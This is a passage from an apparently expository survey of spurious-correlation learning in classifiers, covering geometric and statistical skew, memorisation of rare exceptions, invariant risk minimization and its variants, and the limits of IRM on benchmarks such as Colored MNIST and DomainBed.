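In the example, r is 2/50 = 0.04, and the theorem guarantees a style weight of at least 0.6. This is less than the 0.92 above because the theorem uses a looser bound to keep the proof short. If r is 0.9, so that the exceptions are nearly as hard to fit as the whole dataset, the style weight can't exceed about 0.11. Between these values of r, the theorem's bounds can be too wide to be useful. At r = 0.25, they allow any style weight from 0 to 3.

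If a cow on grass has a margin of exactly 1, moving it to sand lowers the margin to 1 − 2w_s. A style weight of 0.6 gives a margin of −0.2 and a wrong answer, while a weight of 0.11 gives a margin of 0.78 and a right one. The theorem also explains the pattern in the digit experiment. A stronger link between style and label leaves fewer exceptions, which makes r smaller and increases the style weight.

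The effect also occurs outside images. Nagarajan and colleagues selected people from an obesity dataset so that public transport use matched the label in 581 cases and conflicted with it in 10. A max-margin classifier trained on this selection correctly classified 99.5% of new people who fitted the pattern and 57.2% of those who didn't. When trained on the original data, where transport use had almost no link with obesity, it made no mistakes on the test set.

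The theorem does not cover neural networks, for which Nagarajan and colleagues offer experiments and an informal argument. They drew coloured lines on small photographs in ten classes, with the colours matching the class in half of the training images. A ResNet lost at least 10% of its accuracy when the link between colour and class changed at test time. They also found that a network's weights generally had to move further from their starting values to fit more images, a rough counterpart of the growing norm.

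Geometric skew can also explain why accuracy dropped on green-tinted cats and dogs in the experiment described earlier, although tint had no link with species. Each training picture held two copies of one image, one in the blue channel and one in the green. In a bluish picture the blue copy was at 95% strength and the green copy at 5%, and in a greenish picture the strengths were reversed. Adding the channels recovers the original image in both cases. Subtracting green from blue gives the image at 90% strength if the picture is bluish, but a photographic negative if it is greenish.

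A classifier can therefore use the difference between the channels to tell cats from dogs in every bluish picture. In greenish pictures, the same difference indicates the wrong species. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish, so fitting them separately took little extra norm. The style feature here is the species that the difference indicates, which matches the label in 99.9% of the training pictures. When Nagarajan and colleagues raised the greenish share to 10%, accuracy dropped less.

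### Statistical skew: the first steps of training

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier only in the long run, and real training stops much sooner. Nagarajan and colleagues found that stopping early can by itself leave a model dependent on style, even on the four-point dataset, where the max-margin classifier ignores style.

Let p be the share of training examples in which style matches the label. At the start all the weights are zero and every example has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature. For content this average is 1. For style, matching examples contribute +1 and exceptions contribute −1, which gives

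p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

When p = 0.95, the style weight moves 0.9 times as far as the content weight. With no correlation (p = 0.5), the style weight doesn't move.

Later steps correct this imbalance very slowly. The loss shrinks as the answers improve, and the steps shrink with it. For the exponential loss, e^(−yh), the weights after training time t have an exact formula:

w_c = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

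w_s = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.95, these give:

| Training time t | Content weight | Style weight | Style ÷ content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The style weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 here, and never falls, while the content weight slowly outgrows it. Going from a thousand units of training to a million only halves the ratio of style weight to content weight. A weaker correlation makes this ratio much smaller. With p = 0.6, it is already 0.03 at t = 1,000.

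The model classifies all four kinds of example correctly throughout, because the content weight is always larger than the style weight. The remaining style weight can cause errors only when the style is stronger at test time than in training, or the content is fainter. With a style-to-content weight ratio of 0.24, the style would have to be just over four times as strong to reverse an answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues' second theorem extends this to any easy-to-learn task without geometric skew. The ratio of the style's contribution to the content's lies between constant multiples of

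ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both expressions are zero when p = 0.5, grow with p, and shrink only as fast as 1/ln t. For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the two skews appear to account for every kind of failure, because the dependence on style disappears when both are absent.

The skews occur together in most real datasets, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical skew. They began with a balanced set of images in which every digit or small photograph appeared with every style. They then made a second set by duplicating the images whose style matched the label until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Even so, networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to changes in style, for both the digits and the photographs.

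Even the network trained on the balanced set was not fully robust on the photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that neural networks also fail for reasons other than the two skews.

The experiment also implies that showing a model the rare pictures more often can cancel the statistical skew but, by the same reasoning about duplicates, can't remove the geometric skew.

### Memorising the exceptions

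In geometric skew, the weights that fit the exceptions still use content. A network can also fit an exception by using details found in no other picture, such as a particular pattern of leaves.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added noise to a dataset very like the four-point one. Each example had a content number equal to the label, a style number that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 numbers of pure noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where style matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on the test, although a classifier using only the content number would have scored 100%.

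Rough arithmetic shows how noise lets a model rely on style. Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise numbers per example. Using content alone requires a weight norm of 1. Because the style number is ten times as large, a style weight of only 0.1 gives every ordinary example a margin of 1. The exceptions then have a margin of −1 and need to gain 2. Weights built from the exceptions' own noise can add that margin with a norm of about 2√(10/1000) = 0.2, and they barely affect the other examples, whose noise is unrelated. The combined norm is about 0.22, compared with 1 for content alone, so the smallest-norm solution relies heavily on style and memorised noise.

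Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on style than on content when exceptions are few, noise numbers are many and the style signal is strong enough. Earlier work had often attributed this dependence to models having more weights than training examples. But the model in this experiment had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, and the theorem also covers models with fewer weights than examples.

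They identified the preference for large margins as the cause. In this setting, a classifier that gives every example the same margin has to use content alone, because using style raises some margins and lowers others. They therefore tried losses that penalise margins above a set point, and these reduced reliance on style in several image and text tasks.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without noise that is unique to each example. In both cases the model used style first, because it was the stronger signal. Without the noise, the model could reduce the remaining loss on the exceptions only by shifting towards content, and it ended up classifying new examples of every kind correctly. With the noise, it memorised the exceptions, the loss fell to zero and nothing pushed it towards content. They also proved for linear models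 that, in the limit of very large datasets and under conditions similar to Puli and colleagues', a model trained with the noise classifies every new example by style.

There are signs of the same process in the Waterbirds dataset, where networks trained in the ordinary way memorised the few waterbirds on land. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's confidence in the right label for a training picture depended on having trained on that picture. The dependence was greater for rare combinations of bird and background than for common ones.

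They also tested a remedy, which reduces the loss on pictures that a network could classify without training on them and increases it on the others. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 66.4% to 88.1% without using background labels, but gained less than one point on a set of online comments. The Waterbirds result fits the memorisation account but doesn't confirm it, because the remedy also gives the exceptions more weight, which would also help against statistical skew.

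Memorisation is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues give an example in which some labels are wrong. The model learned the true pattern and also memorised the wrong labels, but it was still accurate on new inputs.

### Networks that learn their own features

Most of the mathematics so far concerns linear models with ready-made features, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. Three papers from 2026 extend the theory towards real networks, though each makes its own simplifications.

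Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed networks in a simplified regime where the features hardly change during training. They proved that style dominates the early stages if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the style and content signals, and α is the share of examples in which style matches the label. The factor 2α − 1 is the one from the first gradient step. With α = 0.95, style dominates early on if its signal is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the content's. They also followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds, showing it the birds and the backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

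*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network that learns its own features. The label depends on whether two of the inputs agree (the content), so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the style, equals the label except in a small share λ of cases. Both features grow exponentially at first, but style has a large head start. Once the network has used style to fit the ordinary examples, where style matches the label, their loss is close to zero, so they no longer drive the growth of the content feature. By the time the network would have learned the content without the style input, it gets almost all ordinary examples right and almost all exceptions wrong.

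This result limits the memorisation account. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trains on fresh examples at every step, so memorising them would not help it, yet it still comes to depend on style. Memorisation can make this dependence permanent, but it isn't necessary for the dependence to develop.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays fixed, the paper's simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn the content if exceptions are common enough. The paper also gives a formula for when content overtakes style in an idealised single neuron. Starting from a content weight of 0.001, the formula gives about 27 units of training time if 5% of examples are exceptions, 84 if 1% are, and 571 if 0.1% are.

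The number of examples a network processes at each step may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) concludes that training on the whole dataset at every step favours style, while training on small random batches favours content. In its experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the dependence on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. This doesn't conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, because their proof requires large batches and their simulations used 5,000 examples at a time.

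The analysis by Li and colleagues assumes that separate parts of the network already handle content and style. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this division emerge in their simulations with a fixed share of exceptions. Some neurons came to respond to content and others to style, and the style neurons remained after the network had learned the content. A network can therefore contain the right feature and still give too much weight to the wrong one, which retraining only the last layer is meant to correct.

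## How does invariant risk minimization try to find stable features?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every environment. To find them, it keeps the environments separate instead of pooling them as ordinary training does. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers wanted to distinguish causes from other correlations.

### Causes predict in the same way everywhere

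Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the idea that a rule that predicts an outcome from all of its direct causes stays correct as long as nobody interferes with the outcome directly. Other things can change, and the causes themselves can take unusual values. A rule that leaves out some of the causes, or uses consequences of the outcome, may stop working.

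Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, runs this reasoning backwards. It needs measurements of an outcome and some candidate variables from several environments.

1. Choose a set of variables and fit a rule that predicts the outcome from them.
2. Test whether the rule and the spread of its errors are the same in every environment, and reject the set if they are not.
3. Do this for every possible set, including the empty one.
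4. Report only the variables that appear in all the surviving sets.

The last step makes the method conservative. If the tests wrongly reject a valid set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes has at least a 95% chance of passing. When it passes, every variable on the final list is a true cause.

In one example, Peters and colleagues compared a gene's activity in untouched cells and in cells where experimenters had disabled other genes. The activity varied more in the altered cells, so the empty set failed the test. Once they took a particular second gene into account, they could no longer detect a difference, which makes that gene a plausible cause.

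With a single environment, the method has nothing to compare, so it cannot rule out the empty set and reports no causes. Each additional environment can rule out more sets and so reveal more causes. The user doesn't have to know what changed between environments, only that the change did not directly affect the outcome.

This procedure is impractical for photographs. Twenty variables already form more than a million possible sets, and a photograph has far more than twenty pixels. A single pixel also doesn't make an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore designed IRM to learn useful features from the raw input instead of selecting them from a list.

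### An example with two inputs

They explain the problem with three quantities, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. To make this concrete, let X1 be rainfall, Y the height of a river, and X2 the reading of a gauge that measures the height imperfectly. (The river is an added illustration.) In suitable units,

X1 = noise with variance e²

Y = X1 + noise with variance e²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

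The number e differs between environments. The task is to predict the height from the rainfall and the gauge, using a weighted sum. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, a later essay by one of IRM's inventors, gives the best weights when the rule uses both inputs:

weight on X1 = 1/(e² + 1), weight on X2 = e²/(e² + 1).

These follow from the size of the error in each input. The gauge's error always has variance 1, while the error in predicting the height from rainfall has variance e². A more erratic river has a larger e², so the best rule relies more on the gauge. The table compares a calm river (e² = 1) with an erratic one (e² = 9).

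| Inputs used | Best weights, e² = 1 | Best weights, e² = 9 | Mean squared error, e² = 1 | Mean squared error, e² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gauge only | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Rainfall only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Only the rainfall rule has the same weight in both places. The weights of the other two rules change, which shows that those rules depend on something unstable. Nobody could have seen this from one river.

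The table also shows that the rainfall rule has the largest error at both rivers, which is why ordinary training doesn't choose it. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two rivers gives best weights of 0.17 on rainfall and 0.83 on the gauge, with errors of 0.72 and 0.94. Suppose that at a third river the gauge is stuck at a million, which is one of the changes Arjovsky and colleagues allow. The pooled rule then predicts a height of about 833,000, while the rainfall rule is unaffected.

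Minimizing the largest error across environments doesn't solve the problem either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the errors. In this example, minimizing any such average produces a model that gives the gauge a weight between 0.5 and 0.9.

The rainfall rule is better only if the gauges might later break. If they never do, ignoring them makes the error on the erratic river ten times as large for no benefit. IRM gives up accuracy in known environments to gain protection in unknown ones, which is worthwhile only if the unstable link might change.

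Invariant causal prediction fails on this example. It requires the errors to have the same spread everywhere, but the rainfall rule's errors have variance 1 at one river and 9 at the other. With enough data, it would reject all four possible sets, including the right one.

### The two-level objective

IRM divides a model into two parts. One part, φ, turns the input into features, and the other, w, is a classifier that turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e(w∘φ) be the *risk* in environment e, meaning the average loss of the combined model on data from that environment. The objective is to

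minimize Σ R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w, summed over the training environments,

subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on the same features has a lower risk than w.

The first line is close to ordinary training. The condition excludes any features that would need different classifiers in different environments. Lopez-Paz states the principle as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations."

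For a squared-error loss, the condition concerns only the average outcome for given features. Rainfall therefore meets the condition, because the average height for a given rainfall is the same at both rivers, even though the height at one river varies more around that average. For the usual classification loss with no restriction on w, the condition becomes the environmental invariance defined at the start, in which the label is independent of the environment once the features are known.

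The objective has two levels because each condition contains its own minimization. Checking a single choice of φ requires finding the best classifier for every environment, and training changes φ at every step. The problem is also non-convex, so a method that only ever reduces the objective can get stuck at a poor solution.

### From the objective to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into something a network can be trained on in three steps.

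"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the strict condition with a penalty. Training minimizes the summed risks plus λ times a measure of how far the classifier w is from being the best one in each environment. A larger λ gives invariance more weight relative to accuracy.

The second step is to choose the measure. The obvious choice, the distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, works badly because it can grow as the features approach invariance. Suppose the features are rainfall and c times the gauge reading, and w uses only the rainfall. Invariance requires c = 0. At the calm river the best weight on the second feature is 0.5/c, which is 50 at c = 0.01. The distance therefore keeps growing as c approaches 0 and drops to zero only at exactly c = 0, so gradient descent would move away from the solution.

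Invariant risk minimization uses the slope of the risk instead. If w is the best classifier, a small change to w does not change the risk to first order, so the slope is zero. For the same features, the squared slope is proportional to c²e⁴, which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

The last step removes w. Doubling every feature and halving every classifier weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so w and φ are not separately determined. Worse, a model could shrink its penalty by making the features tiny and the classifier weights huge. Fixing w prevents this, and a single number is enough. With w = 1, φ produces the prediction directly, and the objective becomes *IRMv1*:

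minimize Σ [ R_e(φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over φ.

The classifier w is now a dummy that never changes. It is there only so that the slope can be calculated.

### What the penalty measures

The penalty is zero if, in every environment, multiplying all of the model's outputs by the same number, slightly above or below 1, would not reduce the loss. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it as measuring how much the features could be improved by rescaling them locally.

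The pooled river rule's predictions are too large at the calm river, where the slope is +1.11, and too small at the erratic one, where it is −1.11. Ordinary training leaves the rule unchanged because the two slopes cancel when added. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 2.47. The rainfall rule has a slope of zero at both rivers, so its penalty is zero.

| | Summed risks | Summed squared slopes |
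|---|---|---|
| Pooled rule | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Rainfall only | 10 | 0 |
| Always predict zero | 20 | 0 |

The rainfall rule beats the pooled rule once λ exceeds about 3.4, although a compromise between the two may do better than both until λ is much larger. A rule that ignores its input, as in the last row, also has no penalty, so its only disadvantage is poor accuracy.

No other weighted sum of the two inputs has zero penalty at both rivers. With the calm river alone, infinitely many rules would have zero penalty, including the one that weights rainfall and gauge equally. Each environment adds one equation that the rule must satisfy, and here two equations are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models, but not for neural networks, and the number of environments it requires can grow in proportion to the size of the model.

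"Invariant Risk Minimization" also tested the method on simulated data from three environments, with X1 and X2 each made up of ten numbers. In some versions a hidden factor influenced all the quantities, and in some the inputs were mixed together. IRM estimated the weights on the causes more accurately than either ordinary training or invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the true causes.

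The user has to choose λ, and a poor choice can leave style in the features or make the model inaccurate. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) instead lets λ depend on the features. Training adjusts λ to make the penalty as large as possible, while adjusting the features to reduce it.

### Colored MNIST

IRM's best-known test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues built their version, Colored MNIST, as follows:

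1. Give digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose red or green so that the colour matches the flipped or unflipped label from step 2 in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

The result has the same structure as the river example, because shape influences the label and the label influences the colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 85% of the time on average in training. Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, unlike in the easy tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, where the content completely determined the label.

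| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary network relies mostly on colour, so it does far worse than guessing when the colours reverse. IRM comes within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network given no colour. Neither can average more than 75% using shape alone, because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

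A rule based on colour alone, fitted to the pooled data, would give each answer a confidence of 85%. That is too high in the first environment, where the rule is right 80% of the time, and too low in the second, where it is right 90% of the time. The slopes used in the penalty are about +0.087 and −0.087. These are small, so λ has to exceed about 19 before a shape rule with 75% confidence has a lower total than the colour rule.

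IRM did not remove the dependence entirely. Arjovsky and colleagues measured how often images with each output value had label 1 in each environment. The curves for different environments matched much more closely under IRM than under ordinary training, but they still diverged at extreme outputs, where there were few training images.

Choe and colleagues varied the gap between the two training environments in how often colour matched the label, while keeping the average at 80%. IRMv1 did better than guessing once the gap reached 5 percentage points, and its test accuracy rose towards that of a colour-blind network as the gap grew.

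Another experiment also varied the link between shape and label, by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. The rate at which colour matched the label always differed by 10 percentage points between environments. When the flipping rates differed by 5 points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% test accuracy. When they differed by 10, it did no better than guessing, and at larger differences it relied increasingly on colour. IRMv1 therefore favours whichever feature has the steadier link to the label, whether shape or colour, and someone has to supply environments in which that feature is the content.

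The same construction works with text. Choe and colleagues took sentences labelled positive or negative, flipped a quarter of the labels, and ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. The pairing held for 80% and 90% of sentences in the two training environments and 10% at test. A model trained the ordinary way scored 30.4% on the test, while one trained with IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the misleading punctuation (61.5%).

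The model in that test only averaged the meanings of individual words, and both datasets were built so that the style varied between environments. The experiments show that the penalty can work when environments differ in this way, but ordinary collections of photographs or text may not come divided like that. On broader benchmarks, IRM has not reliably beaten ordinary training.

### Equal losses in every environment

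Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use the same environments with a simpler penalty. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

Σ R_e + β·Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where Var is the variance of the risks across the m environments, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0 this is ordinary training, apart from how much each environment counts.

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule with 85% confidence has a loss of 0.51 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second. The shape rule with 75% confidence has a loss of 0.56 in both. A large β therefore favours shape, even though its loss is higher in both environments. Minimizing the worst loss would keep the colour rule, since 0.51 is less than 0.56. The hope is that if losses barely differ between the training environments, they will also change little when the same kind of difference becomes more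 extreme.

V-REx scored 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test, slightly more than IRM. But Krueger and colleagues note that such scores come from settings tuned on the test set, which a real user wouldn't have. They also proved that a linear model must use the true causal weights if its squared error is equal across three different interventions on each input, provided the noise in the outcome stays the same.

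V-REx can penalize a stable rule when the noise differs between environments. At the two rivers, the rainfall rule has errors of 1 and 9, a variance of 16, while the pooled rule has errors of 0.72 and 0.94, a variance of about 0.01. V-REx therefore penalizes the stable rainfall rule far more than the unstable pooled one. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with unequal noise, where IRM did better. V-REx did better on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades also changed. A high loss in one environment may mean that the model uses the wrong features or that the task is harder there, and V-REx treats both cases the same.

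### Trustworthy probabilities in every environment

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that 90% of the cases it gives a 90% chance turn out positive. Wald and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose requiring a model to be calibrated in each environment separately. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 90% risk of some illness, and the true rate is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. If half the patients come from each hospital, the model is calibrated on the pooled data but not in either hospital.

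A difference like this means that knowing the hospital still helps predict the outcome, even when the model's prediction is known. If the model is calibrated in both hospitals, a 90% prediction means a 90% chance of the outcome in either, and knowing the hospital adds nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, calibration in every environment therefore implies environmental invariance, with the model's prediction as the feature. Wald and colleagues proved that under certain conditions such a model is free of spurious correlations.

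This requirement is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty. A model that is calibrated in every environment has a slope of zero in each, because rescaling its outputs can't reduce its loss. But a model can have zero slopes without being calibrated, because IRMv1 uses only one slope per environment. If the model is overconfident for some inputs and underconfident for others, the two errors can cancel and give a slope of zero.

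### Links that exist in every environment

When the inputs are named variables rather than pixels, a researcher may want to identify the variables that matter rather than train a predictor. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (Li, Sesia and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding variables that remain associated with an outcome in every environment after accounting for all the other measured variables.

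Knockoff methods give each variable an artificial copy, called a *knockoff*. The researcher creates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome, so that they relate to one another and to the real variables just as the real variables do. A model then predicts the outcome from the real variables and their knockoffs together. If a variable has no link of its own to the outcome, it is equally likely to seem more or less important than its knockoff. A variable that is clearly more important than its knockoff in every environment is a credible finding. The method sets its threshold so that, on average, false findings make up no more than a chosen share of all findings, such as 10%.

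Unlike invariant causal prediction, this method can handle hundreds of thousands of variables. Li and colleagues applied it to about 600,000 genetic variants in 500,000 people, with groups of different ancestry as environments. A harmless variant can appear to affect a disease because people tend to inherit it together with an unmeasured variant that does. The variants that people inherit together differ between populations, so a false link in one group may be absent in another.

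The filter tests whether a link exists in every environment, while IRM tests whether the link is the same in all of them. In the river example, the gauge's best weight is 0.5 in one place and 0.9 in the other, so with enough data the filter would keep it. The filter would also keep colour in Colored MNIST. Li and colleagues interpret their findings as causes only where the outcome can't influence the inputs, which holds for genes and disease because people have their genes before they develop a disease. In Colored MNIST the label determines the colour, so colour can be linked to the label in every environment and still be the wrong feature to use.

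## Why has invariant risk minimization not clearly beaten ordinary training?

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 66.9% in the test environment and ordinary training scored 17.1%. Comparisons on photographs have not shown a gap nearly that large, and Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, wrote in 2026 that the evidence for its superiority had been limited. One reason is that a model can satisfy or nearly satisfy IRM's condition while still using style. Another is that most standard benchmarks test a different kind of shift from the one IRM was designed for. A third is that ordinary networks often already compute the right features, and their errors come mainly from how they weight them.

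### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a simple model of data in which the label is +1 or −1. Each content feature is a multiple of the label plus random noise, and the multiple is the same in every environment. Style features have the same form, but their multiples change between environments.

A made-up example shows how this can defeat IRM. Suppose cows are labelled +1 and camels −1, and each image has two style features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives the average feature values for cows, and those for camels are the same with the sign reversed.

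| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Country B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Neither greenness nor brightness meets IRM's condition alone, because the best classifier gives greenness more weight in country A and brightness more weight in country B. But their sum has the same relationship to the label in both countries, so the same classifier is optimal in both and the sum meets the condition. Using the sum with the animal's shape also gives a lower loss than using shape alone, so a model trained with IRM uses both the sum and shape. In a country where cows stand on sand under dull skies, the sum then makes the model more likely to answer "camel".

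A third training country would usually expose the problem. If cows there averaged 2 for greenness and 0 for brightness, the sum would average 2 instead of 4, and no other weighted combination of the two features would pass in all three countries.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that for linear models with more environments than style features, under mild assumptions, every rule that satisfies IRM's condition uses only content, except one that ignores its input. With no more environments than style features, there is generally a rule that satisfies the condition, uses style and has a lower loss than the best content-only rule. The river example has just enough environments, with two rivers and one unstable input. Photograph datasets probably have too few, since photographs can differ in hundreds of ways and a typical dataset has only a handful of environments.

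### Rules that change away from the training data

The problem is worse for neural networks, which are not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a nonlinear rule using a ball around the typical style values of each training environment. The rule uses only content for inputs inside a ball and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else.

When there are many style features, almost all the training data fall inside the balls. With 100 style features and one reasonable choice of ball size, the formula puts at most about four training inputs in a million outside. The IRM penalty is therefore close to zero, and the rule behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training data. But when an environment's style is different enough, almost all its inputs fall outside the balls, where the rule is no better than one learned by ordinary training. If style in that environment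 is strongly enough associated with the wrong label, the rule gets about 97% of its answers wrong.

The theorem proves that such a rule exists, but not that gradient descent would find one, and the construction is rather contrived. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model in effect memorise them. The theorem does rule out any general guarantee that a low penalty in training means invariance elsewhere.

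### A failure with only two bits

Kamath and colleagues found that invariant risk minimization can fail even with enough training environments and no contrived rule. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each either +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour disagrees in a share β of cases, where β is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 at test. The model outputs a number, and its loss is half the squared difference between that number and the label.

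By symmetry, two numbers describe a rule: its output is a in the direction of the shape when colour agrees with shape, and b in the direction of the shape when colour disagrees. The slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when the average squared output equals the average of output times label. In an environment with a given β, this means

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

The brackets on the left are the shares of cases in which the two inputs agree and disagree. For the same two kinds of case, the brackets on the right are the share in which shape is right minus the share in which it is wrong.

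Both sides are straight lines in β, so if they are equal for two values of β, they are equal for all. A third or a hundredth environment of this kind adds no further restriction. Matching the terms that contain β gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. Matching the remaining terms then leaves four solutions:

1. a = b = 0, which ignores the input.
2. a = b = 0.8, which uses only shape.
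3. a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which uses both.
4. a = 0.294 and b = 0.956, which also uses both.

All four have zero penalty, so the training loss decides between them, and the third has the lowest.

| | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss at test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
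| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than ordinary training does, and a larger λ increases that dependence. This happens because IRMv1 uses only one slope per environment, the weakness described above in connection with calibration. When β is 0.2, the best output is 0.946 if the inputs agree and 0.385 if they disagree. The third solution is therefore slightly overconfident in one case and underconfident in the other, and the two errors cancel. With no restriction on the classifier w, the original two-level objective would allow only the first two solutions and select shape.

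The example is less alarming than it looks in the table, because all three rules follow the shape and so give the same yes-or-no answers, differing only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST that matches the example, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training.

They also found that the exact condition is fragile. In one case with three environments, IRM found the shape rule. When they changed the percentages by half a point or less, as random sampling might, only the rule that ignores its input still satisfied the condition exactly. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

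### Features that reveal the environment

IRM's condition compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that a network can therefore satisfy the condition by learning features whose values never overlap between environments. For example, if the environments are two countries, with most of the cows in one and most of the camels in the other, a network can learn to recognise the country. Its features then take different values in each country, so the condition has nothing to compare, and the country alone predicts the animal quite well.

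The Colored MNIST Plus dataset tests invariant risk minimization (IRM) on images whose colour helps reveal which training environment they came from. Green is common in the first environment and red in the second. In the first, 90% of the images belong to class 1, and in the second only 10% do, so a network that merely identified the environment could predict the label correctly 90% of the time. Shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time, as in the original Colored MNIST. At test time, half the images belong to each class, and red goes mostly with class 1 instead of class 0. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the links between colour, environment and label were stronger than the link between shape and label. Balancing the classes within each environment did not prevent the drop.

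The original Colored MNIST avoids the problem because its two training environments are too similar for a network to tell apart. For IRM's penalty to work, the environments must differ in how style relates to the label, but not so much that the network can tell them apart. Guo and colleagues added a second penalty that makes the features of each class overlap between environments, which improved accuracy on their data.

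### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests that is the best-known practical comparison. Its first version compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Two, including Colored MNIST, contained altered digits. The others included Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures and PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each test held out one environment and trained the model on the rest.

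Every algorithm has settings, such as IRM's λ, that are hard to choose when the test environment is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test environment. They compared three ways of picking the best combination: by accuracy on unused pictures from the training environments, on a training environment left out of training, and on the test environment itself. The last is a form of cheating, included for comparison. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

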